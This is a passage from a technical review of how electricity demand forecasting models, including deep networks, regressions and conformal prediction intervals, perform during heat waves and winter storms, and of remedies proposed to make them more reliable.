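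Some pretrained models may be tested on heat waves that were in their training data. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that a widely used collection of training data contains the electricity demand of Victoria, Australia, twice, and that a public benchmark tests models on the same series. The benchmark also gives models the actual temperature of the day to be forecast, so its results don't include the effect of errors in weather forecasts.

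A median can completely hide large errors in extreme weather. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) compares models by their median error and ranks Chronos-2 with outside inputs first. If a storm affects 2% of the forecasts and those are already among the worst, their errors could triple without changing the median.

### Do deep networks lose more accuracy than a simple regression?

There is no good evidence on whether deep networks forecast demand better or worse than regressions in extreme weather. None of these studies gives a deep network and a regression with proper temperature terms the same weather forecasts and compares their day-ahead errors on the same extreme days.

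Several results show that deep networks aren't always more accurate overall. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) tested ten models on daily demand from late August 2022 to early February 2023, a period that includes Winter Storm Elliott. A Transformer on its own had a MAPE of 5.39%. Tree ensembles that made the final prediction from the Transformer's features had MAPEs between 2.1 and 2.8%. The most visible errors came at very high or low demand, which the study attributes to a lack of training examples. It gives no separate figure for those days. Tree ensembles also have difficulty predicting demand outside the range of their training data.

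In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives recent days more weight, came within 2% of the best pretrained model. The test covered 38 houses in Iraq for up to 30 days ahead, and these results are for the first week. All three deep networks that could take recorded weather as an input did worse with it than without it, and the error of one, N-HiTS, was 11% larger. According to the study, the weather records may be unreliable, so the result may reflect bad inputs more than a weakness of deep networks. Single houses are also much less predictable than a grid, because one family's absence can affect a house's demand more than the weather does.

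*A comparative assessment of deep learning models for day-ahead load forecasting* (2023) used a regression on the models' errors to try to isolate the effect of temperature. Temperature had a notable effect, but it varies with the season and the time of day, and according to the study, the regression couldn't reliably separate their effects. All the deep networks beat the naive benchmarks on average, but those are easier to beat than a regression with weather inputs.

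*R$^2$Energy* (2026) gives the clearest comparison by type of weather, but for wind and solar generation instead of load. It reports forecast results separately for heat waves, rainstorms and other conditions, and finds that more complex networks were not more robust. Solar output was easier to predict in heat waves because the sky is usually clear. Load has no such advantage, so this finding doesn't carry over, but reporting results by type of weather would suit load forecasts well.

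Whether a deep network loses more accuracy than a simpler model in extreme weather also depends on how the loss is measured. Suppose a network's error rises from 1% to 3% in a cold spell and a regression's rises from 4% to 6%. The network's error triples while the regression's grows by half, but both rise by two percentage points and the network is still more accurate. Operators need to know the error in extreme weather, in megawatts, more than its ratio to the error on ordinary days.

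On theoretical grounds, how a model extrapolates beyond its training data probably matters more than whether it is deep, so a deep model could easily do better or worse than a shallow one in a single storm.

### What a sound test requires

In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue that average error on unseen data hides the failures that matter, and give Winter Storm Uri as an example. They want each test to be defined by a specific scenario, the exact changes it makes to the data, and a level of difficulty. Tests of load forecasts should start with real storms, because the actual load is known for at least some of them.

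Researchers should hold out whole storms for testing. If they assign hours to training and testing at random, a model can learn the load at 3 and 5 a.m. on a freezing night and then only has to interpolate the load at 4 a.m. Splitting by date prevents this, but the test then includes only storms from the last year or two. An alternative is to leave out one storm, train on everything else, and repeat this for each storm in the record. If the model uses a one-week input window, the week after the storm should also be left out of training, because inputs from that week still include the storm. Five storms then give five results, regardless of how many hours they lasted. Researchers should make all tuning decisions without the held-out storm, and test pretrained models only on storms that came after their training data ended.

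Researchers should define extremes by weather, before they look at any errors. One set of days could be those when the population-weighted temperature passes a fixed cold or heat threshold. Another could be days when the temperature drops sharply within 12 hours, since operators' errors have often been largest at the start of a storm. The test should also include days when forecasters predicted severe cold that didn't arrive, as in PJM in January 2026. Without them, a model that always predicts too much load in winter would look excellent.

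Every model should receive archived weather forecasts issued no later than the operator's deadline. Repeating the test with the actual weather shows how much of the error comes from the load model. Utilities can do this more easily than universities because many already have the archives.

For each storm, the results should include the signed error at the peak, the largest under-forecast and the hour it occurred. Hours with load shedding need a separate label because recorded load was below demand. The same table should give these errors for a regression with temperature terms, a forecast that repeats recent load, and the operator's published forecast. If the deep network is 5% too low at the peak and the regression is 9% too low, the network has helped, even if its error is several times larger than usual.

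Engineers can test a model at temperatures beyond the record by feeding it artificial weather. They take a real day at −5 °C, lower every temperature by one degree, then two, and so on down to −15 °C, adjust any wind-chill input to match, and plot the predicted peak. By the Texas formula, load should rise by about 17 GW between −5 and −12 °C. A flat line suggests that the model can't extrapolate, and a falling one may mean that it has learned from data recorded during power cuts. One of Nam and Seo's models of household demand predicted that demand would start to fall once the temperature dropped below −13.3 °C. They judged this implausible and preferred another model.

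The same test works for heat, but the curve is harder to judge because real demand can saturate, so a flattening curve may be correct. Engineers should also run the test with ordinary and high past loads, to imitate the first and third days of a cold spell. Nobody knows the true load at these temperatures, so the test can reveal a bad model but can't prove that a model is accurate.

This test needs no new data and no access to the model's internal workings, so an operator can run it on a supplier's software before winter. ERCOT had 16 days between its software upgrade on 6 December 2022 and the arrival of Winter Storm Elliott. Switching the holiday marker on and off for an artificially cold day would have shown how much load the new version subtracted for a holiday, and whether it made the subtraction twice.

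## Do prediction intervals hold when the weather is extreme?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual load with a stated probability, such as 90%. An interval with the same width in all weather misses the actual load far more often in storms, because forecast errors grow. Debnath and Mia report that their Bayesian Transformer avoids this problem, but their study has serious flaws and no independent test has confirmed the result. Some calibration methods have mathematical guarantees, but only for the long-run average, which can meet its target even if every interval misses during a storm.

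### Setting reserves from a range

Operators keep spare capacity, called reserves, in case load exceeds the forecast. They can't work out how much they need from a forecast of 60 GW alone. If load has a 5% chance of exceeding 63 GW on an ordinary day and 68 GW during a cold front, they can hold 3 GW of reserves on the ordinary day and 8 GW during the cold front.

California's grid operator, CAISO, bases some of its reserves on the estimated error in its day-ahead forecasts of net load, which is load minus wind and solar output. It estimates the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that error for every hour and uses them as its downward and upward reserve requirements, according to a webinar Q&A from ESIG (2024), an association for grid engineers.

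CAISO chose the 90th percentile instead of the 97.5th for the launch of these reserves in May 2026. The lower percentile costs less, but net load should exceed the upward reserve in one hour out of ten instead of one in forty. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026) recommend an even lower percentile if the reserves prove too expensive.

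### Randomness and ignorance

Load forecasts are uncertain for two reasons. Even in familiar weather, load varies with what millions of people happen to do. Researchers call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and more data can't remove it. A model may also have no data on how load behaves in some kinds of weather. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

If randomness in demand and disagreement between models that fit the data equally well are independent, their variances add. Suppose randomness has a standard deviation of 1 GW, and disagreement has a standard deviation of about 0.5 GW on a mild day and 4 GW on a record-cold night. The total standard deviation is then √(1 + 0.25), or 1.1 GW, on the mild day and √(1 + 16), or 4.1 GW, on the cold night. With bell-shaped errors, the 90% interval should widen from about ±1.8 GW to ±6.8 GW. A model that accounts only for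 randomness would give ±1.6 GW in both cases.

### Coverage, sharpness and pinball loss

Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the intervals. If 90% intervals contain the load in 850 of 1,000 hours, their coverage is 85%, five points too low. Like MAPE, coverage can hide a short failure when it is calculated over a whole year. If the intervals miss all 72 hours of a three-day storm and cover 90% of the other hours, coverage for the year is still 89.3%.

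Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, usually measured by their average width. An interval from 0 to 200 GW would always contain the load of any grid discussed here, but would be useless. If two models' intervals both contain the actual load 90% of the time, the model with 5 GW intervals is more useful than the one with 9 GW intervals.

A quantile is a value that load should stay below with a given probability. The 5% and 95% quantiles together form a 90% interval. Engineers train models to predict quantiles with the pinball loss. With q as the predicted quantile, τ as its probability and y as the actual load, it is

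loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose a model predicts a 95% quantile of 64 GW. If load reaches 66 GW, the loss is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If load is 62 GW, the loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Because predicting too low adds 19 times as much loss as predicting too high by the same amount, training raises the prediction until only about 5% of loads lie above it.

### How models produce intervals

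The most direct way to produce a prediction interval is to give a model one output for each quantile. Outside the range of the training data, these outputs extrapolate the same way as the model's other forecasts. In a tree ensemble, both ends of the interval stay constant beyond the last temperature split, so if that split is above −5 °C, the interval is the same at −25 °C as at −5 °C. Even if the training data include a severe storm, one storm is not enough to estimate how high load would go in the worst of twenty.

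Quantile models can also miss too often in ordinary use. In *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026) used gradient boosting to predict quantiles of ERCOT's net-load forecast error. In 2024 and 2025, the nominal 90% intervals covered 85.8%, even with monthly refitting. Net load was below the interval in 4.95% of hours, close to the intended 5%, but above it in 9.3%, so nearly all the extra misses were in the direction that leaves a grid short of power.

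An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their forecasts is a measure of model uncertainty. The spread can be too small because the networks share the same data and design. If all their forecasts level off at about 60 GW on a night when load reaches 77 GW, the ensemble gives a narrow interval around the wrong value. The spread also leaves out randomness in demand unless each network predicts that too.

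Dropout sampling gets a similar spread of forecasts from one network. For each forecast, the software switches off a random set of the network's units, for example 10% of them. A hundred runs then give a hundred slightly different forecasts. The size of the spread depends partly on the share of units switched off, which engineers usually choose for good results on ordinary data. In unfamiliar weather, the spread may not grow as fast as the error.

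### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets the width of the intervals from a model's past errors. In the simplest version, engineers keep some days out of training and rank the absolute errors on those days. With 99 such days, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin on either side of the next forecast. If the next day is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. Conformalised quantile regression starts from predicted quantiles and moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount, so the width of its intervals can still vary with the weather.

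The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but it requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A storm breaks this assumption. Suppose the margin from 99 ordinary days is 2 GW, and a cold front then brings errors of 5, 9 and 6 GW on three successive days. These errors all rank at the top instead of falling at random places in the ranking, and they come together because the same weather caused them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this as a general problem, in which coverage falls when more of the new cases come from a group that is harder to predict.

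Even when errors are exchangeable, the 90% coverage is guaranteed only as an average over all days. Engineers can calibrate extreme days separately, but only if they can identify them in advance. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power cuts caused by weather, found that coverage did not hold within hazard classes. Forecasters could not have used those classes in real forecasts because they came from reports written after the storms.

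For load, a forecaster could group past cases by forecast temperature. A 90% interval then needs at least nine past cases within each group, because with eight, the chance that the next error is no larger than the worst so far is only eight in nine, or about 89%. The hours of one storm count as about one observation, so nine cases would require roughly nine storms.

#### Giving similar days more weight

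Weighted conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced, counts past errors more heavily if they come from conditions like those ahead. The weight for given conditions is

weight = probability in the forecast period / probability in the calibration data

If mornings at −10 °C make up 1% of the calibration data but half of the coming week, each past one gets a weight of 50, the ratio of the two shares. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) explains that the coverage guarantee holds only if the relation between inputs and demand has not changed and engineers know this ratio or can estimate it well.

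A severe storm can violate both conditions. School closures and appeals to save power change the relation between weather and load. If the coming temperature has never occurred in the data, no past error gets any weight, and the method can only give an infinitely wide interval. That interval correctly reflects the lack of data, but an operator can't use it to set a reserve. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes another version that gives more weight to recent errors. This works for gradual change, but on the first morning of a cold spell the recent errors come from ordinary days.

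#### Adjusting after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference widens the intervals after too many misses and narrows them after too few. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues used this rule, updating it once a day:

new miss rate = current miss rate + 0.005 × (0.10 − share of hours missed)

The miss rate in the formula is the target the method uses to choose the next interval. Suppose this target is 10% when a storm begins, and the intervals miss all 24 hours of the first day. The rule lowers the target by 0.005 × 0.9, to 9.55%. Because of the day-ahead deadline, this change first affects the intervals on the third day, when the method aims for 90.45% coverage instead of 90%. The method also adds the storm's errors to its history, but one day makes up only 1% of a 100-day history. A three-day storm would be over before the intervals had widened noticeably.

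The delay is longer for forecasts made further ahead. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) corrects temperature forecasts five days ahead, so each correction has to wait five days for the outcome.

A larger step speeds up the response but makes the intervals unstable. With a step of 0.1 instead of 0.005, one fully missed day would lower the miss rate to 1%, and a second would push it below zero, making the interval infinite. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six adaptive methods on electricity demand in New South Wales, Australia. Overall coverage was between 92.7% and 95% for all six, but one method missed seven half-hours in a row, and another had intervals of infinite average width. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) found that small steps made coverage recover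 very slowly after a change.

The adaptive guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, including one with storms, but it limits only the average miss rate, and only loosely over short periods. With the settings above, the average over D days is guaranteed to be within 182/D of 10%. That allows a deviation of 25 percentage points over two years and any miss rate at all over three days.

In practice, Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues got much closer, with coverage of 90.3 to 90.5% over the two years. A version that treats upward and downward misses separately brought each miss rate close to 5%, but raised average total reserves from 7,535 MW to 8,571 MW. Recalculating the margin from the last 100 days gave almost the same overall coverage as the basic adaptive rule. The test period includes the storms of January 2024 and January 2025, but the researchers don't report separate results for them.

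### The Bayesian Transformer

Debnath and Mia report coverage in extreme weather. Their Bayesian Transformer combines dropout sampling with random variation in some of its weights and in its attention scores, which control how much each part of the input influences the others. It predicts seven quantiles, and a final step adjusts them to match observed frequencies in early 2021. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for day-ahead forecasts.

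| Model | PJM, all hours | Five grids, heat waves | Five grids, cold snaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, point forecast | 81.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Transformer, point forecast | 83.1% | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| LSTM with quantile outputs | 87.6% | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Ensemble of five Transformers | 89.2% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| Transformer with conformal intervals | 90.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Bayesian Transformer | 90.4% | 89.6% | 90.1% |

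The contrast between 89.6% and 64.7%, prominent in the study's abstract, is not a fair test of LSTMs. The study's LSTM outputs a single number, and Debnath and Mia don't explain how they turned it into an interval. One chart shows a fixed margin of ±2 GW and another ±1.2 GW, while the results for PJM list an average interval width of 7.2 GW. Any fixed margin covers a smaller share of hours when errors grow. If errors are normally distributed, a margin that covers 90% of ordinary hours covers 59% when the errors double and 42% when they triple.

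Conformal intervals are a better comparison, and the Bayesian Transformer's coverage is only about one percentage point higher than theirs. However, the conformal result is hard to explain. Debnath and Mia say that these intervals have a fixed width. After allowing for grid size, the average error of the model with these intervals was about 2.6 times as large in heat waves as in ordinary conditions, so fixed-width intervals should have covered less than half of the heat-wave hours, but the reported coverage is 88.7%. Either the intervals varied with the weather in a way the study doesn't describe, or some of the figures are wrong.

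The ensemble's coverage of 89.2% is also surprisingly high. Debnath and Mia use the five networks' forecasts as the range of possible loads. If the actual load behaved like a sixth forecast, it would fall between the lowest and highest of the five only two-thirds of the time. For coverage to reach 89.2%, the forecasts would have to differ more from each other than from the actual load.

The Bayesian Transformer's own coverage figures are also inconsistent. At PJM, 5.0% of loads fell below its 5% quantile and 95.1% fell below its 95% quantile, so 90.1% must have fallen between them, but the study reports 90.4%. This difference is small, but it matters because the model's lead over the conformal intervals is also small.

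#### How wide were the intervals?

The study gives no interval widths for extreme weather, so its coverage figures can't show how useful the intervals were. The Bayesian Transformer's average error in heat waves, 2,104 MW, allows a rough estimate of the width. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 90% interval would have to be about ±4,300 MW, or 4.4% of the average peak load of the five grids. An operator could plan with an interval that wide, although PJM's day-ahead errors of 6.6% and 7.2% during Winter Storm Elliott would have fallen outside it.

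One chart shows the interval for Texas widening just as a heat wave begins, 36 hours into a 72-hour period. The study's formulas give the network only past load and weather, which should not indicate the hour when the heat will start. Debnath and Mia also write that real use would require weather forecasts instead of observed weather. If the network received observed weather for the hours it was predicting, the test left out weather forecast errors, and coverage would probably be lower in real use.

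#### The figures for Winter Storm Uri

Debnath and Mia report coverage of 88.9% for the Bayesian Transformer and 58.3% for the LSTM during Winter Storm Uri. But they tuned the model on data from the same months, so this is not a test on unseen data.

They also describe no correction for the power cuts, which kept recorded load far below demand. When the cuts held load to 45 GW, an interval from 40 to 50 GW would count as a success even if customers wanted 77 GW. The 88.9% is therefore no evidence that the intervals would have helped an operator prepare for Uri.

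#### How much to trust the study

Parts of the text are unintelligible. A passage on earlier research refers to "P video cards and mega-bert standalone architectures", and the word "nanowires" appears in the discussion of forecast horizons. Another passage dates Uri to 2016 rather than 2021. The text also cites the paper that introduced the Transformer, which is about machine translation, for the claim that better load forecasts save tens of millions of dollars a year.

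The study's numerical problems are more serious than its bad writing, which doesn't prove that the experiments were wrong. Intervals that widen in unfamiliar weather plausibly do better than fixed ones, but the study is not good enough evidence that the Bayesian Transformer keeps its coverage near 90% in extreme weather, or that it does so better than simpler methods.

### Other evidence from real forecasts

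Other researchers have tested intervals on grid operators' own forecasts, but they mostly report averages over all weather. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, built conformal intervals around NYISO's day-ahead forecasts for 111,010 hours between January 2014 and August 2026. The nominal 90% intervals contained actual demand 89.5% of the time, and their average width was about 5.8% of the forecast.

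Coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) gives a formula for how much variation to expect if errors are exchangeable. With a year of hourly data for calibration and another for testing, coverage should stay within about 0.9 percentage points of 90% in 19 cases out of 20. Zhai and colleagues used a different calibration period, but the 6.7-point shortfall in 2016 is far too large for that to explain. Their results don't show whether the misses came in extreme weather. Intervals could fail for 36 whole days and still reach 90% coverage for the year, and those days could include every severe cold spell and heat wave.

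*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that 90% prediction intervals from LightGBM covered only 63 to 82% of actual values, depending on the task, after a lasting rise in a data centre's use. Most of the training data came from before the rise. Continuously correcting the intervals raised coverage to between 87 and 88%. The correction had time to work because use stayed high, whereas a cold spell may last only three days.

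The most relevant independent evidence comes from CAISO. In *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty*, Motley (2023) compared ways of setting reserves over about 500 days, including the 2022 heat wave. A regression method called mosaic needed smaller reserves on average than percentiles taken directly from past errors, with similar coverage over longer periods. But the two methods' coverage differed widely on the most extreme days, and Motley expressed concern in the slides about coverage in extreme heat. CAISO planned to use the regression on days without extreme weather and to develop a way to change the percentile on days with it.

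The new reserves went through their first regional heat event on 24–27 July 2026. In July as a whole, operators made manual adjustments in 19% of hours, down from 61% in July 2025, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026). The drop suggests the reserves reduced the need for manual corrections, but these figures don't measure how often net load exceeded the reserves in the heat. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), which tested intervals on daily demand in Victoria, Australia, recommends checking how often, and by how much, demand exceeds the upper limit during high-demand periods before using intervals to set reserves.

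## Which remedies improve forecasts in extremes?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make load forecasters more reliable in extreme weather, but the measured gains are mostly modest and come from small tests, some with weak comparisons. Grid operators have also changed how they work since Winter Storm Elliott. Several forecast later storms well, but nobody has separated the effect of the new methods from that of easier weather.

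### Penalties for implausible forecasts

Ordinary training penalises a network only for missing the recorded load. Abubakkar and colleagues also penalise forecasts that conflict with what engineers know about demand in Texas. Their networks minimise

loss = mean squared error + 0.1 × band penalty + 0.05 × jump penalty

With F as the forecast for an hour, T as the temperature and D(T) as the Texas temperature-demand formula, the two penalties are

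band penalty = mean of max(0, |F − D(T)| − 2σ(T))²

jump penalty = mean of max(0, |F − previous hour's F| − 4,800)²

Here σ(T) is the typical spread of load around the curve at temperature T. The band penalty applies only when the forecast is more than 2σ(T) from the curve, and the jump penalty applies only when the forecast changes by more than 4,800 MW from one hour to the next.

The table compares versions with and without each penalty, using the root-mean-square error in the 142 test hours with unusual load.

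| Penalties | Error (MW) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,861 | |
| Band only | 1,695 | −8.9% |
| Jump only | 1,742 | −6.4% |
| Both | 1,587 | −14.7% |

The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the penalties correct different mistakes. But the networks predicted only one hour ahead, using observed weather, and Abubakkar and colleagues don't report how much the error in those 142 hours varied between training runs.

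It is also unclear why the band penalty helps. The formula ignores the hour and the year, so the band must be several gigawatts wide, while the networks' average error is only about 1 GW. Forecasts that accurate fall outside the band mainly when the actual load does too, and the penalty then pulls them away from the actual load. If load is 5 GW above the band, a forecast x GW above the band has a loss of (5 − x)² + 0.1x². This is smallest when x is about 4.5, so training favors a forecast about 0.5 GW too low. Some of the measured gain may come from steadier training rather than from the temperature curve.

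About 220 real hourly changes in the training data also exceeded the limit, possibly including the steepest rises in cold fronts. The penalty does little harm at these weights, because for a real jump of 6,000 MW it would shrink the predicted jump by only about 110 MW.

Low weights also limit how much the penalties can correct. During Winter Storm Uri, power cuts held recorded load to about 45 GW, while the formula gives 77 GW at −12 °C. If the band extended 10 GW on each side, the penalty would raise the network's learned value from 45 GW to only 47 GW.

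The penalties apply only to hours in the training data, which is a more serious weakness at record temperatures. After training, nothing keeps the forecast inside the band at −20 °C. Engineers could also compute the band penalty at invented temperatures, because it needs no recorded load, but the band itself would then be an extrapolation. Its centre at −20 °C is 101 GW, and no load in the Texas data exceeds 85.4 GW. The formula also leaves out saturation in extreme heat, so the penalty could push forecasts too high there.

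### A regression for temperature and a network for the rest

A hybrid model includes the temperature curve in the forecast itself, so the curve still applies after training. Engineers first fit a regression of load on temperature and calendar variables. They then subtract its predictions from the recorded load and train a neural network or tree ensemble on the remainder. The forecast is the sum of the two models' predictions. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* takes this approach, with a random forest as the second model.

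In the example of a Texas night at −12 °C after training data that stop at −5 °C, a tree ensemble alone was 16.5 GW too low, while a regression line with the curve's slope at −5 °C was only 2.3 GW too low. If a tree ensemble models the load that the regression leaves unexplained, the hybrid is also about 2.3 GW too low, because the trees' correction stays constant below −5 °C. This flat extrapolation is a weakness when trees predict the whole load, but here it stops the correction from growing. A neural network is riskier in this role because its correction can keep growing outside the data. If the correction slopes by 0.5 GW per degree at −5 °C and continues at that rate, it changes the forecast by 3.5 GW at −12 °C.

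The order of fitting matters because, if engineers train the regression and the network together, the network may learn much of the temperature effect and leave the regression's temperature curve too flat.

A hybrid can still make the same error as its regression. In the earlier example of saturation at 40 °C, a constant forecast was 5.0 GW too low, while a parabola was 10.3 GW too high. Adding a parabola to a tree ensemble would therefore roughly double the error, though an over-forecast is usually less dangerous. Engineers have to decide how the curve continues at each end, and it may need to keep rising in extreme cold but level off in extreme heat.

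### Giving rare hours more weight

If a forecaster's error is 5 GW during three extreme days and 1 GW in every other hour of a five-year record, those three days make up only about 4% of the squared-error training loss. Multiplying the loss in each of the 72 extreme hours by 24 raises their share to about half. Fitting those hours better then lowers the total loss substantially, even if ordinary forecasts get slightly worse.

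Giving a storm more weight in training adds no information about how demand responds to other storms. If the only severe cold in the data came on a holiday weekend with high wind, a model trained with heavy weight on that weekend may predict similar load whenever it is severely cold. Engineers can check for this by leaving out one storm at a time and choosing the weight that gives the best forecasts for the omitted storms, but this requires data from several storms.

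Giving extreme hours more weight can make forecasts worse if their labels are wrong. If the 72 hours came from the power cuts during Uri, a model that predicted true demand would differ from the recorded load by about 14 GW on average. With a weight of 24, those hours would account for nearly nine-tenths of the loss, and training would mainly teach the model to reproduce the cuts. Engineers need to remove or correct such hours before giving extremes more weight.

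Some researchers train neural networks to generate artificial samples of extreme conditions. Hu and colleagues include such methods among the existing approaches to rare events, and object that many of them need substantial retraining, expert knowledge or data from the new conditions. Artificial samples can fill gaps between known storms, but they add no measurements of how people use electricity in colder weather than those storms brought.

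### Fine-tuning on similar days

Transfer learning starts with a network that has learned the daily and weekly pattern of load from days with ordinary weather. Engineers then fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on a small set of extreme days.

Wan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting Under Extreme Weather via Sample Screening and Fine-Tuning*, choose the days for fine-tuning by their similarity to the conditions ahead. They use weighted dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to align two curves and penalizes larger shifts more. A front that arrived at noon can then match one that arrives at 3 p.m. They use the fine-tuned network in extreme weather and the original one on other days, so fine-tuning can't make ordinary forecasts worse.

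In extreme temperatures, this method lowered the MAPE by 3.25 percentage points for load and 5.59 points for net load. The relative improvement depends on the original error, since 3.25 points is half of a 6.5% error but only a quarter of a 13% error. The method needs a rule for switching between networks. If two nearly identical days fall on opposite sides of the threshold, their forecasts may differ by several gigawatts. A wrong weather forecast can also lead the method to use the wrong network.

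Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Supplied Load Prediction under Extreme Weather Conditions*, tested transfer learning in Fujian, on China's southeastern coast. They trained a network on about 300 ordinary days from 2018, then fine-tuned it on about 20 extreme ones. During fine-tuning, they updated only the upper layers and used a low learning rate so that the network would retain what it had learned from the ordinary days.

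The MAPE in extreme weather was 2.84%, which is 28% lower than the 3.96% for a network trained only on the extreme days. That network is a weak baseline, because 20 days are very little data for training a deep network from scratch. The gain over a model trained on all 320 days matters more, because an operator would already have such a model.

Wang and colleagues write that they searched the 2018 records for days that met their criteria for extreme weather and found eight, which they used for validation. They don't explain how this fits with the 20 extreme days used for fine-tuning, or whether the two sets overlap. Seven of the eight days fell during cold waves in January and December, and the eighth had humid southerly winds in March, so the results don't cover summer heat.

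The researchers also tried a simpler correction. Their network made systematic errors at three times of day (early morning, midday and early evening), so they added an input that marks each period. The average error fell on all eight days, by about a fifth on 14 January. An operator can easily look for such patterns, but should test the fix on storms other than those in which the pattern was found.

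### AdaCNP

Hu and colleagues' method, AdaCNP, selects relevant past cases without retraining. The name stands for adaptive conditional neural process, a network that predicts a new case from a set of examples. To forecast the next day, it works as follows:

1. The software draws a set of past days from the archive.
2. A network turns the inputs and load of each past day into a list of numbers that summarises it.
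3. Another network places the past days and the coming day in a shared space, using only their inputs, such as temperature and the calendar.
4. A small network scores how relevant each past day is to the coming one.
5. The software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
6. It averages the summaries from step 2 with these weights.
7. A final network combines this average with the coming day's inputs, and outputs a mean and a variance for each of the 24 hours.

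The weights in step 5 are

weight of a day = exp(its score / τ) / sum of exp(score / τ) over all days in the set

The parameter τ controls how selective the method is. If three past days have similarity scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% when τ is 1. When τ is 0.25, the most similar day gets 98%. The standard version of the method weights all days equally, so each of these would get a third, and a hundred mild days would outweigh one cold day.

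#### The 22% claim

The detailed results in Hu and colleagues' study don't support the abstract's claim of 22% lower mean squared error than the strongest baseline in extreme periods.

| Data | AdaCNP | Standard version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 0.95 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Dataset labelled ISO-NE | 0.10 | 0.11 | 9% |

The second pair is heavily rounded, but even the most favourable rounding gives a reduction of only 17%. On the PJM data, the gain is about 22% against a weaker baseline, whose error was 1.21. The 4% gain on the same data is smaller than the spread of about 0.1 that Hu and colleagues report for each method. A 4% cut in squared error also lowers the typical error in megawatts by only about 2%.

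Most of the models compared with AdaCNP were closely related to it. The exception, a Gaussian process, had about 80 times AdaCNP's squared error on the PJM data, which suggests a problem with how it was set up. The comparison includes no regression with temperature terms and no grid operator's forecast. The dataset labelled ISO-NE predates New England's grid operator. It covers a North American utility from 1985 to 1992, so its temperature-demand curve is probably out of date.

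Hu and colleagues call a day extreme if its load curve differs strongly from those of the seven days before and after it. As with the flagged hours in the Texas study, such days need not have extreme temperatures, so their results don't show how much AdaCNP helps in severe cold or heat.

#### When no past day is similar

If the coming day is colder than any in the archive, the weights don't reflect that all the past days are poor matches, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10. For such a day, the forecast depends on how the final network extrapolates.

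A good match may also be missing by chance, because the software draws its set of past days at random. If it draws 100 days from an eight-year archive, a particular record-cold day has about a 3% chance of being included. Engineers could reserve places for the most severe days. They could also measure how much tomorrow's weather differs from the nearest past day's, and warn the operator not to trust the forecast when the difference is too large. Neither step supplies load data that the archive lacks.

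### Simulated data and data from other regions

Engineers can simulate demand during cold that is missing from the load records. They take the temperatures of a severe storm, such as the one in December 1989, and run them through a model of today's buildings, with their insulation, heat pumps and backup heaters. They add the demand that doesn't depend on weather and train the forecaster on the total. A building model can represent backup heaters switching on below a certain temperature, and heaters or air conditioners reaching their limits, which a temperature-demand curve fitted to milder days would leave out.

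The simulated load is only as accurate as the assumptions about equipment and behaviour. An error of 1 kW per home across six million electrically heated homes is 6 GW. Engineers should first simulate a recent storm whose load they know, such as one from January 2025, and correct the model until it reproduces the peak. Even then, a simulation can't show how many schools or factories would close in a worse storm.

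Pooling uses real data from other grids. A northern grid may have many hours of data at −15 °C when a southern one has none. But northern homes may have better insulation or heat with gas, so a southern model can't simply copy their response to cold. It is safer to share the parts of a model that are likely to be similar, such as the effect of a holiday on the daily pattern, and fit the temperature sensitivity separately for each grid.

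Pooling also adds fewer independent storms than it seems to, because one Arctic outbreak can cover several grids. If the errors of five grids in the same storm have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent observations. Grids on different continents would add more independent storms, but their customers' buildings and habits also differ more.

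### Updating during the event

An operator can also correct a model as its errors become known. One simple rule adds half of the latest known shortfall to the next forecast. A day-ahead forecast prepared in the morning can use the previous day's complete results but not the current day's, so the correction arrives two days after the error. The table shows the effect of this rule in a three-day cold spell when the uncorrected forecast is 5.6 GW too low each day.

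| Day | Error without correction (GW) | Error with correction (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, cold arrives | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Wednesday, cold | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Thursday, cold | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| Friday, mild | 0 | +2.8 |
| Saturday, mild | 0 | +2.8 |

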